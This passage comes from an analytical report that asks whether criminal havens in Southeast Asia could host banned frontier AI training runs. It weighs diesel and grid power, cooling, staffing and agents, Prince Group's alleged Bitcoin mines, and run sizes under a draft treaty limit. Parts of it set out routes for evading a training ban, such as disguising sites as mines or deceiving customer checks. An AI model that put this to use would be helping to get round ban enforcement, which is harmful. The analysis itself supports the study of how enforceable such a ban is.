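China's government would have considerable influence over any large sale. It could order a domestic manufacturer to account for its output, and it could pressure neighbouring countries, as it did Myanmar over the scam compounds. If China had joined the ban, the government could use both powers to enforce it. If China hadn't joined, a private group would still need the government to overlook the export of tens of thousands of chips that Chinese companies wanted.

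## Electricity, cooling and engineers

On 5 February 2025, Thailand cut off 20.37 megawatts of electricity it had been selling to five border areas of Myanmar, to try to stop the scam compounds there. A one-gigawatt training site in the same place would need about fifty times as much power, and Thailand would have the same reasons to withhold it.

Thailand's power cut mostly hurt people outside the scam centres. Bangkok Post's *Power cut to scam centres along Myanmar border* quotes a resident of the border town of Payathonzu who had seen big generators arrive over the previous two days. The scam centres kept running on them while locally owned shops closed. The lights stayed on in Shwe Kokko that night, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). By November, three out of four people relied on solar panels, a rescue worker in Myawaddy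 told The Japan Times.

Thailand had already cut electricity to Shwe Kokko and KK Park in 2023, but both compounds switched to generators and kept growing. Justice For Myanmar's *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025) counts more than a hundred new structures at Shwe Kokko's main compound between December 2022 and December 2024. The group also saw evidence that a subsidiary of Thailand's state oil company had sold fuel to a militia business that supplied compounds with electricity. Pinkaew Laungaramsri, a professor at Chiang Mai University, told Brunwasser in *Final crackdown?* that some Thai authorities had wanted the power restored because they were losing income too.

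Thailand also stopped exporting fuel in 2025, and local people told Brunwasser that this had the biggest effect. Myanmar's military government blocked the other route, from the interior, where more than 40 fuel trucks waited at one checkpoint. The price in Shwe Kokko rose to almost 20,000 kyat (nearly $10) a litre before fuel sold out, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta blocks fuel to eastern border scam center town* (2025).

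Five weeks after the ban began, residents said that armed groups were getting fuel to the scam gangs while ordinary people struggled to find any, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand’s power and fuel cuts hurting ordinary Myanmar residents* (2025). Filling stations in Mawlamyine, a city in the neighbouring state, could sell diesel to the border towns for more than double the local price, a resident said in BNI's *Illegal Fuel Smuggling to Payathonzu and Myawaddy Causes Diesel Shortage in Mawlamyine*. But the route remained fragile. On 3 March 2026, a new Thai export ban and the war in the Gulf closed all of Myawaddy's major filling stations by midday, according to Mizzima's *Fuel shortages paralyze Myawaddy and Tachilek* (2026).

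### Running a data centre on diesel

A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying that by the power in kilowatts and by 24 hours gives the litres needed each day. The table assumes that a tanker lorry carries 30,000 litres and that diesel costs 71 baht (about $2.11) a litre. Thai PBS World's *5km queue of Burmese drivers crossing into Mae Sot to refuel* gives that price for the weeks after the 2025 ban.

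| | 20 megawatts | One gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel per day | 130,000 litres | 6.5 million litres |
| Tanker lorries per day | 4 or 5 | about 216 |
| Fuel bill per year | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Fuel for a 30-day reserve | 3.9 million litres | 194 million litres |

Scam groups could afford the fuel. Even if the compounds under the Border Guard Force had used all 20 megawatts themselves, fuel would have cost them less than 3% of their estimated yearly income. Fuel for a gigawatt site would cost more than that whole income, and about eight times what a legal site in the United States pays for electricity. The table's figures are for total power, so a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment would need more than a gigawatt once cooling is included.

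The quantity matters even more than the price, because smuggling works best with small loads. Some of the fuel that reached Myawaddy in 2025 crossed the border in the tanks of ordinary cars. At 50 litres a car, supplying 20 megawatts would take 2,600 trips a day, which is difficult but conceivable with the help of a few lorries. A gigawatt data centre would need 130,000 car trips a day, or a tanker every seven minutes, day and night. Even if enough fuel got past a ban to supply every scam compound in the area, the data centre would shut down once its reserve ran out. A month's reserve would need a tank farm holding about 78 Olympic swimming pools of diesel, which would be visible to satellites and could be set on fire by a single strike.

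Buying electricity from Thailand would be cheaper but no safer. To stop suspected illegal use, the Thai utility has often had to cut off whole lines, including legitimate customers, according to The Nation's *PEA clarifies on supply of electricity to border areas of neighbouring countries*. That made officials hesitate to cut power to the scam compounds. A gigawatt site would need its own high-voltage line, which Thailand could switch off without cutting power to legitimate customers such as hospitals.

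Gas turbines, which helped Colossus 2 start quickly, need a pipeline or a constant supply of liquefied gas. Solar panels don't depend on a neighbour once installed, but they produce nothing at night. Averaging one gigawatt around the clock would take five or six gigawatts of panels, covering perhaps 60 square kilometres, plus enough batteries to last until morning.

### What national grids could supply

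A group could instead connect to the host country's grid. In Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, a gigawatt site would take between a quarter and two-fifths of the electricity the grid now delivers.

| Country | Installed capacity | What the grid delivers | One gigawatt as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 6,725 MW | about 3,400 MW in February 2026 | 29% |
| Laos, domestic grid | 5,075 MW | 2,674 MW at most | 37% |
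| Cambodia | 5,932 MW | about 2,550 MW on average in 2025 | 39% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because the Cambodian figure is a yearly average and the Laotian one is a maximum.

Myanmar is the least promising of the three. The Nation's *Myanmar's new 'Economic Rate' sets electricity tariff at US$0.45 per unit* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the country's generating capacity and its output to insurgent attacks and declining gas production. A new 500-megawatt gas plant allowed the government to end power rationing in February 2026, according to The Nation's *Power rationing ends in Myanmar as supply rises* (2026), but rationing returned on 5 October. The electricity ministry warned that high demand could cause a nationwide breakdown, as Xinhua's *Myanmar begins rotational power distribution amid rising dry-season demand* (2026) reports. At the new industrial price of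 45 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt site would cost $3.9 billion a year. Kayin State received only about 58 megawatts from the national grid in 2022, even after its supply had almost tripled.

Cambodia's grid is better. Its capacity grew by 14.4% in 2025, and consumption reached 22,361 gigawatt-hours, according to AKP's *Cambodia’s Power Capacity Grows 14.4% to Almost 6,000 MW in 2025* (2026). The country has also stopped importing electricity from Thailand, according to Open Development Cambodia's *Electricity production*, so Thailand can't cut off its power as it did in Myawaddy. But a one-gigawatt site would increase Cambodia's electricity consumption by as much as nearly four years of national growth at the 2025 rate. AMRO, a regional economic monitoring office, reports in its *Annual Consultation Report Cambodia 2026* (2026) that 43% of firms experience outages.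 The average is 0.9 outages in a typical month, and 2.3 for garment makers.

Laos has the most power to spare, at least on paper. The International Trade Administration's *Laos Country Commercial Guide* puts total capacity at more than 11,600 megawatts, over twice what the domestic grid can draw on, and 2024 electricity exports at over $2.6 billion. Hydropower provides about 70% of Laos's output, so the country has to import electricity in the dry season. The domestic transmission system had 237 outages and voltage drops in the first half of 2025, according to the Vientiane Times.

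Laos once supplied 500 megawatts to cryptocurrency miners, so a poor country with a weak grid can supply about half the power a gigawatt site needs. The Star's *Laos plans to pull plug on crypto miners by early 2026* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the government had cut that supply to 150 megawatts and was considering ending it. The government wanted the electricity for industries that would do more for the economy, including AI data centres. An AI developer might therefore be welcome in Laos, but it would be negotiating with the energy ministry rather than with a corrupt police chief or a militia commander.

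Electricity is therefore a serious obstacle in the havens of mainland Southeast Asia, but not in Russia, which has well over 200 gigawatts of generating capacity and could power a site this size if its government agreed.

### Why interruptions are expensive

Most computing in a large pretraining run is synchronized. Each group of chips works on a different batch of data, and then all the groups combine their results to update the model's weights. No group can start its next batch until that exchange finishes, so a single faulty chip or cable can stop thousands of other chips. The operators then replace or bypass the faulty part, load the last saved copy of the run, called a checkpoint, and repeat the work done since.

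Meta's run on 16,384 H100s had an unexpected interruption about every 3.1 hours. If each chip in a 100,000-chip run failed at the same rate, the run would stop every half hour. A simple formula estimates the share of time lost:

Share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M) + R/M

Here s is the time to save a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints, M the average time between interruptions and R the time to restart. The middle term is there because a fault strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Suppose saving takes one minute and restarting five. With an interruption every 3.1 hours and a checkpoint every 20 minutes, the operators lose about 13% of their time. With an interruption every half hour, they lose over 40% even if they save every eight minutes.

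Newer methods reduce these losses considerably. Operators can keep checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring machines, which is much faster than writing them to disk. Software can also drop a failed group of chips while the others continue. If saving a checkpoint took five seconds and restarting took one minute, the 100,000-chip run would lose only about 11% of its time. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, so one group can go offline for a while without stopping the rest.

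These methods deal with scattered faults, but a blackout stops every machine at once and erases checkpoints held only in memory. The operators then have to wait for the power to return and restart from the last copy on disk. A single blackout won't ruin a run, but long daily cuts would badly delay it. In October 2026 DVB reported that townships in Myanmar's Ayeyarwady region would lose power for 18 hours a day. With only six hours of power a day, a four-month run would take 16 months. At a 30% yearly risk of losing the host's protection, that delay would lower the chance of finishing a run at an existing site from 89% to 62%.

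Large training runs can also destabilise a weak power supply. Thousands of chips pause together while they exchange results or save a checkpoint, then resume. Meta saw its power use jump or drop by tens of megawatts almost instantly. A large grid can absorb such swings, but 20 megawatts is all the power Thailand used to sell to the five border areas. A site running on generators would need batteries or other equipment to smooth its demand, and engineers who knew how to tune that equipment.

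### Keeping the chips cool

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Fans and cold air can cool H100 servers, but the newest racks pack so many chips together that air can't carry the heat away fast enough. In the usual form of liquid cooling, coolant flows through a metal plate pressed against each chip. Pumps send the warmed coolant to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to a second loop of water that carries it outside to fans or cooling towers.

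A rack using 120 kilowatts needs about 170 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10°C. When the flow stops, the chips slow down or switch themselves off very quickly to avoid damage, so the pumps need backup power as much as the computers do. Cooling towers lose water by evaporation, and a gigawatt site that removed all its heat this way would lose about 36 million litres a day. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, avoid this loss but use more electricity and work less well in hot weather.

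Maintaining the liquid cooling is routine work but requires a trained crew to do it safely. Grit or bacterial growth can block the narrow channels inside the metal plates, and the wrong mix of additives can corrode the metal. Technicians test the coolant, change filters and check thousands of connections for leaks, which can destroy a server. They also need spare pumps and fittings that match the equipment, which a haven site's owner would have to stock in advance.

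A smaller cluster of H100s would avoid much of this work. Its owner could cool it with air, and the 20 megawatts that Thailand cut off would be enough to run more than 10,000 of the chips.

### Who would build it and train the model

A frontier project needs several kinds of specialist, few of whom could do one another's jobs:

- Construction needs high-voltage electricians, pipe welders, cooling engineers and people who can test the whole system under load before the chips arrive.
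- Daily operation needs crews who work in shifts to maintain power and cooling, technicians who replace failed parts, and network engineers who can trace one bad cable among tens of thousands.
- Training needs people who can collect and clean trillions of words of data, write software that keeps thousands of chips busy, choose the model's design and settings, and recognise when a run is going wrong.

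Frontier training doesn't need an enormous staff by the standards of ordinary industry. DeepSeek listed about 200 contributors on its paper describing R1. If a haven group paid 200 people $2 million a year each, the wages would come to $400 million, about 5% of the yearly cost of a legal gigawatt site. Finding experienced people who would accept would be harder than paying them.

Scam compounds fill some of their jobs with forced labour. This works because the tasks are simple and scripted, and a manager can count messages sent and money received. An engineer forced to work on a training run can do far more damage, in ways that are hard to notice. A small change to the data or software might spoil the model weeks later and look like an honest mistake. Only another expert could tell that it was deliberate, and the group would have to trust that expert.

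However, coercion has produced advanced engineering before. Engineers in the Soviet Union's prison design bureaus developed military aircraft, including the Tu-2 bomber, which Andrei Tupolev designed while under arrest. But the Soviet state could offer freedom as a reward, threaten the engineers' families and draw on a whole country's factories and free specialists. A militia that kidnapped a dozen AI engineers could make similar threats but would have none of the other advantages, and foreign governments would be looking for the missing people.

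Willing staff could do much of the work without moving to the haven. Software engineers can control a cluster from another country, and a satellite link would carry their commands even if the training data had to be delivered on drives. Ransomware groups already hire programmers remotely. Conti's low wages suggest that many competent programmers will work for criminals if the job is remote, the pay is steady and their own police aren't interested. The wages are weaker evidence about AI specialists, who are scarcer and have much better legal jobs to lose.

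Programmers who work for criminals also have to be careful where they travel. US authorities arrested Alla Witte, a Latvian programmer who wrote code for Trickbot, when she arrived in Miami in February 2021. South Korea extradited another Trickbot developer, the Russian Vladimir Dunaev, to the United States later that year. Both went to prison. A haven protects people only while they are there, so it doesn't protect an engineer who logs in from a country that enforces the ban.

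An engineer who might otherwise earn millions legally would want a great deal of money to accept that risk. A training ban could lower that price by putting some frontier specialists out of work, though most could presumably move to permitted AI jobs. Some might also join because they thought the ban was wrong. Governments could watch for these people fairly easily at first, since few people have led a frontier run and most of them have published papers under their own names.

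### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could reduce the number of people a group has to recruit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October 2026, agents at the company succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves their answers to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

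| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks also changed, but the trend is still steep. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reach a similar conclusion about public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

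Monitoring is probably the most useful of these skills to a haven group, because somebody has to watch a large run day and night. Meta's engineers had automated most of their responses to faults by 2024, and needed significant manual work only three times in 54 days. Agents at OpenAI have also taken over some troubleshooting from human support teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. So a haven group could probably manage with a much smaller night shift than a developer needed a few years ago.

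Judgement is harder to replace. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". The researchers sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning was still a small part of what agents did, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

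In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. A project of 200 people that made the same cut would have 120 left. This overstates how many people a haven group could do without, because OpenAI's staff are unusually good at choosing tasks for agents and spotting bad results. The agents themselves would be cheap, at about $105 million a year for 120 people if each matched OpenAI's median use of $2,400 per researcher per day.

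A group using a commercial agent would also be sending details of a banned project to a company that could report it or close the account. The group could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own chips, but that agent would probably be weaker. Neither agent can weld a pipe, replace a pump or splice a cable, so technicians would still have to live at the site.

A project that needed 30 trusted engineers instead of 200 would be easier to keep secret because it would have far fewer possible informants. If AI agents keep improving at the 2026 rate, the shortage of willing specialists may stop being much of an obstacle well before a militia can get a gigawatt of electricity.

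## Bitcoin mining linked to criminal groups as a counterexample

The best evidence against the argument comes from Bitcoin mining, because American prosecutors allege that a scam group used its profits to run some of the world's largest mines. A Bitcoin mine is a building or a row of shipping containers full of machines that guess numbers. When a machine finds a number that meets the network's rule, its owner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives newly created coins. The machines can't train AI models, but a mine needs capital, electricity and cooling, as an AI data centre does.

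### What prosecutors allege about Prince Group

Chen Zhi founded Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with more than 100 businesses in over 30 countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) charges him with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. Prosecutors allege that the group ran at least ten scam compounds in Cambodia and put some of the proceeds into bitcoin mining through Warp Data in Laos, Warp Data's subsidiary in Texas, and LuBian, a Chinese operation that also had mines in Iran.

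The alleged purpose was laundering. A group can spend stolen money on machines and electricity and get back new coins with no criminal history. Chen allegedly boasted that the profit was considerable "because there is no cost", since the victims' money paid the bills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), a separate filing in which the government seeks to keep Chen's bitcoin, only 30% of the funds reaching LuBian's addresses were newly mined, compared with more than 80 or 90% at most mining operations. FBI analysts concluded that the group was probably mixing in other money. A launderer may accept losses that would close an ordinary mine in exchange for clean coins, which a training run doesn't produce.

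Prosecutors give no power figures for the mines. They describe LuBian as the world's sixth-largest mining operation for part of the time it was active, and Tom's Hardware's *China accuses Washington of stealing $13 billion worth of Bitcoin* cites an estimate that it controlled about 6% of the network's computing power. The complaint supports a similar figure. Between 24 April and 28 December 2020, one wallet linked to LuBian directly received about 11,116 newly mined bitcoin, just under 5% of the roughly 240,000 created by the whole network in that time.

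In 2020 the Bitcoin network drew very roughly 8 gigawatts, and 5% of that is 400 megawatts. Prince Group may not have owned all of LuBian's machines, because the news site The Rage describes LuBian as a mining pool, in which several owners can combine their machines and share the rewards.

Even 400 megawatts of mining would have cost far less than an AI data centre of the same power. The Block's *A new licensed bitcoin mining farm is getting set up in Iran* (2020) describes a farm of 6,000 machines that cost $7.3 million. Machines of their speed use about 1.3 kilowatts each, so the farm would have drawn about 8 megawatts and cost a little under $1 million per megawatt. An AI data centre costs about $38 million per megawatt. At the farm's price, 400 megawatts of mining would have cost less than $400 million, which would buy about 10 megawatts of AI data centre.

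The group may have had much more than that to spend. One alleged conspirator boasted in 2022 that it had earned over $30 million a day in 2018, or about $11 billion a year. At that rate, it could cover the $44 billion cost of a large AI site in four years. The boast looks inflated, because the complaint also cites estimates of $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year for Cambodia's entire scam industry.

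The bitcoin is firmer evidence. Prosecutors say that by about 2020 Chen held approximately 127,271 coins. They were worth $3.5 billion when they left his wallets in December 2020, and about $15 billion when the United States filed for forfeiture in October 2025. The smaller sum would have paid for about 8% of the AI site, or for roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at today's prices for smuggled chips.

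### Who took the coins

The American government has not explained how it got the bitcoin. Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that someone hacked LuBian in December 2020 and that the coins then sat almost untouched until June 2024, when they moved to new wallets. Nobody outside the government knew who controlled those wallets until prosecutors announced the case against Chen.

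China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said in November 2025 that the United States had probably led the hack. It argued that an ordinary thief would have cashed out instead of waiting nearly four years. Other theories include an inside job and a flaw in how LuBian generated its passwords. The Chinese account is about who took the coins and does not clear Chen, whom China is prosecuting itself.

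Chen denies the American charges. In March 2026 his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the forfeiture case, arguing that the government had failed to link the coins to any crime. No court has ruled on whether scam money paid for the mines.

Victims of terrorist attacks who have won damages against Iran are seeking the bitcoin, and some allege that LuBian was a joint venture with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Prosecutors say the coins have only the weakest connection to any Iranian entity. If that allegation is true, LuBian was partly a state project and is a weaker example of what a criminal group can do alone.

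### How Chen lost his protection

Prosecutors allege that Prince Group bribed officials, including members of China's police and security ministries, for advance warning of raids. They also allege that Chen kept a ledger of hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements to associates for bribes and luxury purchases. The arrangements seem to have worked from about 2015 until the end of 2025, far longer than a training project would need.

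They failed within three months of the American indictment. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen, revoked his citizenship and sent him to China, Caproasia reports. Cambodia extradited his associate Liu Ren in June, according to *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (Zhang, 2026). Chinese police formally arrested Chen on 6 July. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reports that prosecutors have since dropped a count of concealing criminal proceeds and added counts of copyright infringement and intentional injury. Intentional injury can carry the death penalty.

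The American forfeiture case continues. In June 2026 the government asked the judge to make Chen and Prince Group answer written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026). In October Cambodian courts froze nearly $1 billion of the group's assets, including casinos, according to Halvorsen's *Cambodia Freezes Nearly $1B in Prince Group Assets* (2026).

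A low average withdrawal risk can therefore be misleading. Chen's protection lasted a decade while foreign governments put little pressure on Cambodia, but it collapsed quickly once they increased the pressure. They would probably also increase pressure over a banned training run.

### Smaller mines in Mexico and Thailand

In September 2026, Mexican authorities raided a cryptocurrency farm in the mountains of Puebla. Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid* reports about 300 graphics processors, a transformer and eight satellite antennas at the site. The operators had probably tapped power near a hydroelectric dam. The farm was the fourth of its kind found in the region since early 2025.

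The farm was probably mining a currency other than Bitcoin. Its graphics processors can run AI models, unlike the specialised machines in a Bitcoin mine. At 300 watts each, the 300 processors would draw about 90 kilowatts, less than one rack of the newest AI chips. The farm shows that a criminal group can bring computers, power and an internet connection to a remote place, but only on a tiny scale.

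A Thai case involves far more electricity. Investigators say that a network of illegal mines used about $28 million worth of electricity without authorisation, and that its Chinese investors were laundering money from scams and online gambling. The Block's *Thailand issues arrest warrant for Chinese businessman* (2026) names Wang Yicheng, a former leader of a Thai-Chinese trade association, as a key figure. Thai authorities charged Wang with theft and computer offences in November 2025 and believe he has left the country.

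At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, $28 million buys 27 megawatts of continuous power for a year. That is more than the 20 megawatts Thailand used to sell to the five Myanmar border areas, though the network had several mines and may have run them for more than a year. The group allegedly took this power from Thailand's own grid, without needing a militia across the border.

### How mining differs from frontier training

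| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | The owner loses income while the machines are off | One fault can stop thousands of chips, and operators must repeat recent work |
| Networking | Each machine works alone and needs only a slow internet link | Chips constantly exchange results through fast, matching switches |
| Removal | The owner can unplug the machines or haul away whole containers | The newest racks depend on liquid cooling and heavy electrical equipment |
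| Resale | The machines are useless for other work | The chips have many buyers, including smugglers' customers |
| First income | Within days of starting the first machines | After the run ends, if the model earns anything |
| Staff | Mostly electricians and technicians | Also specialists in data, networks and training software |
| Chip supply | A Chinese company makes most of the machines | US export controls cover the best chips |

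Mining tolerates interruptions because every guess is independent, like a lottery ticket. A mine that shuts for a month loses that month's income but no accumulated work. In January 2021 Iran shut a licensed, Chinese-backed mine at Rafsanjan to save electricity, according to CoinDesk. The mine had reportedly been using 175 megawatts. IranWire reports that a member of parliament announced that April that it would reopen. A gigawatt AI site could also resume from a checkpoint after a three-month shutdown, but by Epoch AI's figures its owner would have spent about $2 billion on idle equipment and buildings.

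Bitcoin mining can also recover after a whole country cracks down on it. China had 69% of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2020, according to a University of Cambridge estimate reported in Fortune (2021). When the Chinese government cracked down in 2021, the network lost about half its computing power within weeks, but it had recovered by the end of the year. Many owners had shipped their machines abroad. Containers make such moves easier. For example, Dataprana (2025), a lawful mining developer, installed 30 megawatts of mining equipment in 30 containers in Texas.

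Early income reduces the risk further. At an average price of about $12,000, the coins that reached LuBian's wallet over eight months in 2020 were worth roughly $130 million before electricity costs. A mine owner can install one container, use its earnings to help pay for the next, and stop if the host becomes unreliable, but a frontier developer can't start small in this way.

AI hardware's one advantage over mining machines is its resale value. A mining machine loses value when the price of bitcoin falls, which is when its owner is most likely to need the money. After the 2022 crash, miners in Laos owed about $20 million in charges, and the government wrote off half, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Lights Dim on Laos’ Brief Bitcoin Dream* (2025). Someone who recovered AI chips from a failed site could probably sell them quickly, perhaps for more than the manufacturer's price.

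Chip controls are the biggest difference between Bitcoin mining and frontier AI training. Bitmain, a Chinese company, makes 90% of Bitcoin mining machines, according to Fortune (2024), and Laos let miners import their equipment tax-free. A group buying mining machines could therefore use ordinary dealers and customs forms instead of smugglers.

If the allegations are true, some criminal groups have ample capital and can run power-hungry computing. Prince Group apparently had billions of dollars and a share in hundreds of megawatts of mining. Such groups would still face the obstacles specific to training, above all getting chips and specialist engineers, as well as the cost of the very largest sites.

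A mine might still help a group start an AI project, because the site already has a power connection. Legal miners are using their connections this way. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the mining company Hut 8 signed a 15-year AI lease worth at least $9.8 billion, on a Texas campus approved for up to a gigawatt. Mining would also be an innocent explanation for a substation and rows of fans in satellite images. But the owner would have to add networks and better cooling, and at 400 megawatts the servers and networks alone would cost about $10 billion at legal prices.

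### Why the mines were outside Cambodia

Prosecutors place the mines in Laos, Texas, China and Iran. They name none in Cambodia, where Prince Group had its compounds and presumably its strongest protection. The group seems to have used its haven to make money and then invested much of that money elsewhere.

Warp Data was one of 15 companies that Laos licensed to mine or trade cryptocurrency, for a fee of roughly $500,000 each, so it didn't need a corrupt police chief to tolerate it. The government also charged miners $1 million for every 10 megawatts they used. Mining was conspicuous, consuming more than a third of the country's electricity output in 2024, but the group allegedly concealed the source of its money.

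This fits the theory of hold-up, since an owner of expensive equipment would rather have a licence than an informal promise. But official permission was not permanent. China banned mining, Iran suspended it in the summer of 2021, and Laos has been cutting miners' power. The owners could accept this risk because they had bought cheap machines that earned money from the start.

Under a training ban, participating governments could not license a frontier run, so a group could not use the legal route that Warp Data used. It could instead lie about what its computers were doing. Prince Group allegedly had practice at this sort of deception. A shell company used to launder money through Warp Data told an American bank to expect about $2 million a month in deposits, then received about $28 million in February 2019 alone. Data centres that must identify their customers' real owners, as the November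 2026 export rule requires in some cases, would face the same kind of deception even in countries that are not havens.

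## How the size of the training run changes the answer

Prince Group's alleged bitcoin mines may have drawn about 400 megawatts. The largest AI training run of 2026 probably needed a similar amount of power, but a run using about 1.3 megawatts could break the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Whether a haven suits frontier training depends heavily on which of these runs counts as "frontier".

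So far, "frontier training" has meant the largest runs of the time. Someone who cares mainly about what a model can do might instead define it by a fixed level of capability, such as that of OpenAI's GPT-5. The run needed to reach that level gets smaller every year as methods improve. Under a ban, the frontier could also be the legal limit, since governments would worry about any run above it. The argument that havens suit frontier training poorly is strongest for the largest runs and weakest for runs just over a legal limit.

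### The limit in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

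The draft would also give governments 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

This limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting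 it too low. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a better model than it did in 2025.

Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

With 2025 methods, a run just above the limit would produce a weaker model than many that already exist, some of which anyone can download. A criminal group would need a better method, or a purpose that no existing model served, to make such a run worthwhile.

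### Chips, power and cost for five sizes of run

The table again assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each H100. It also assumes that each chip, with its share of the server and network, draws 1.3 kilowatts, and that a complete site costs $50,000 per chip at legal prices. These power and cost figures are close to those for Amazon's New Carlisle site, about 1.27 kilowatts and $48,000 per H100-equivalent.

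| Run | Total FLOP | H100s | Days | Power | Rough cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the draft treaty's limit | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 29 | 1.3 MW | $50 million |
| DeepSeek-V3-sized | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 43 | 2.6 MW | $100 million |
| GPT-5-sized | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 15,400 | 124 | 20 MW | $770 million |
| Grok 4-sized | 5 × 10²⁶ | 120,000 | 121 | 156 MW | $6 billion |
| Largest of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 300,000 | 125 | 390 MW | $15 billion |

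OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, so the figure in that row is an approximation. It lies between Epoch AI's estimates for two Anthropic models from the same year, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training, which were giving better returns. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. On the table's assumptions, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the lower figure for GPT-5 is plausible.

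The training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, is the source of the last row and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. That row's figure may be too low. The computing used in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and a year of that growth after Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A one-gigawatt site could handle either amount, since it can perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a run of this length.

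The costs in the table are for a site built for a single run. A company that reuses its hardware pays far less for each run. Grok 4, for example, cost around $500 million to train, or only $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. But the table leaves out the experiments that precede the final run. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and training in 2025. A group that copied published methods could skip many of those experiments, though it would probably still need some to get the methods working on its own cluster.

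### Which obstacles remain for smaller runs

The 20 megawatts that Thailand once sold to the border areas could power a GPT-5-sized training run lasting about four months. If cooling added 20 to 50% to the chips' power use, the supply would support only 10,000 to 13,000 chips, and the run would take five or six months. Newer chips would shorten the run because they do more work per watt, but they are harder to cool.

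Diesel could also power this run. At the prices around Myawaddy after the 2025 fuel ban, four months at 20 megawatts would cost $34 million, less than 5% of the cost of the site. A run at the treaty limit would need one tanker lorry every three or four days. The largest run of 2026 would need 84 a day, which no militia could reliably get. Laos, however, once supplied cryptocurrency miners with more power than that run would use.

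For training runs below the current frontier, electricity is no longer decisive, and the argument depends on chips and withdrawal risk. Both are still serious obstacles to a GPT-5-sized run. Its 15,400 chips would be about 5% of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China in 2025, and the site would cost $1 billion to $1.3 billion at smugglers' prices. Prince Group could apparently have paid that, but few other criminal groups could.

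Suppose the group takes eight months to build the site and four to train the model, with a 30% chance of losing its protection during that year. If it could recover only 20% of the value of a $1 billion site, the expected loss would be $240 million. That would add about a quarter to the cost of the project, which might not deter a group that badly wanted the model. But a run of this size is no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI extrapolated in 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

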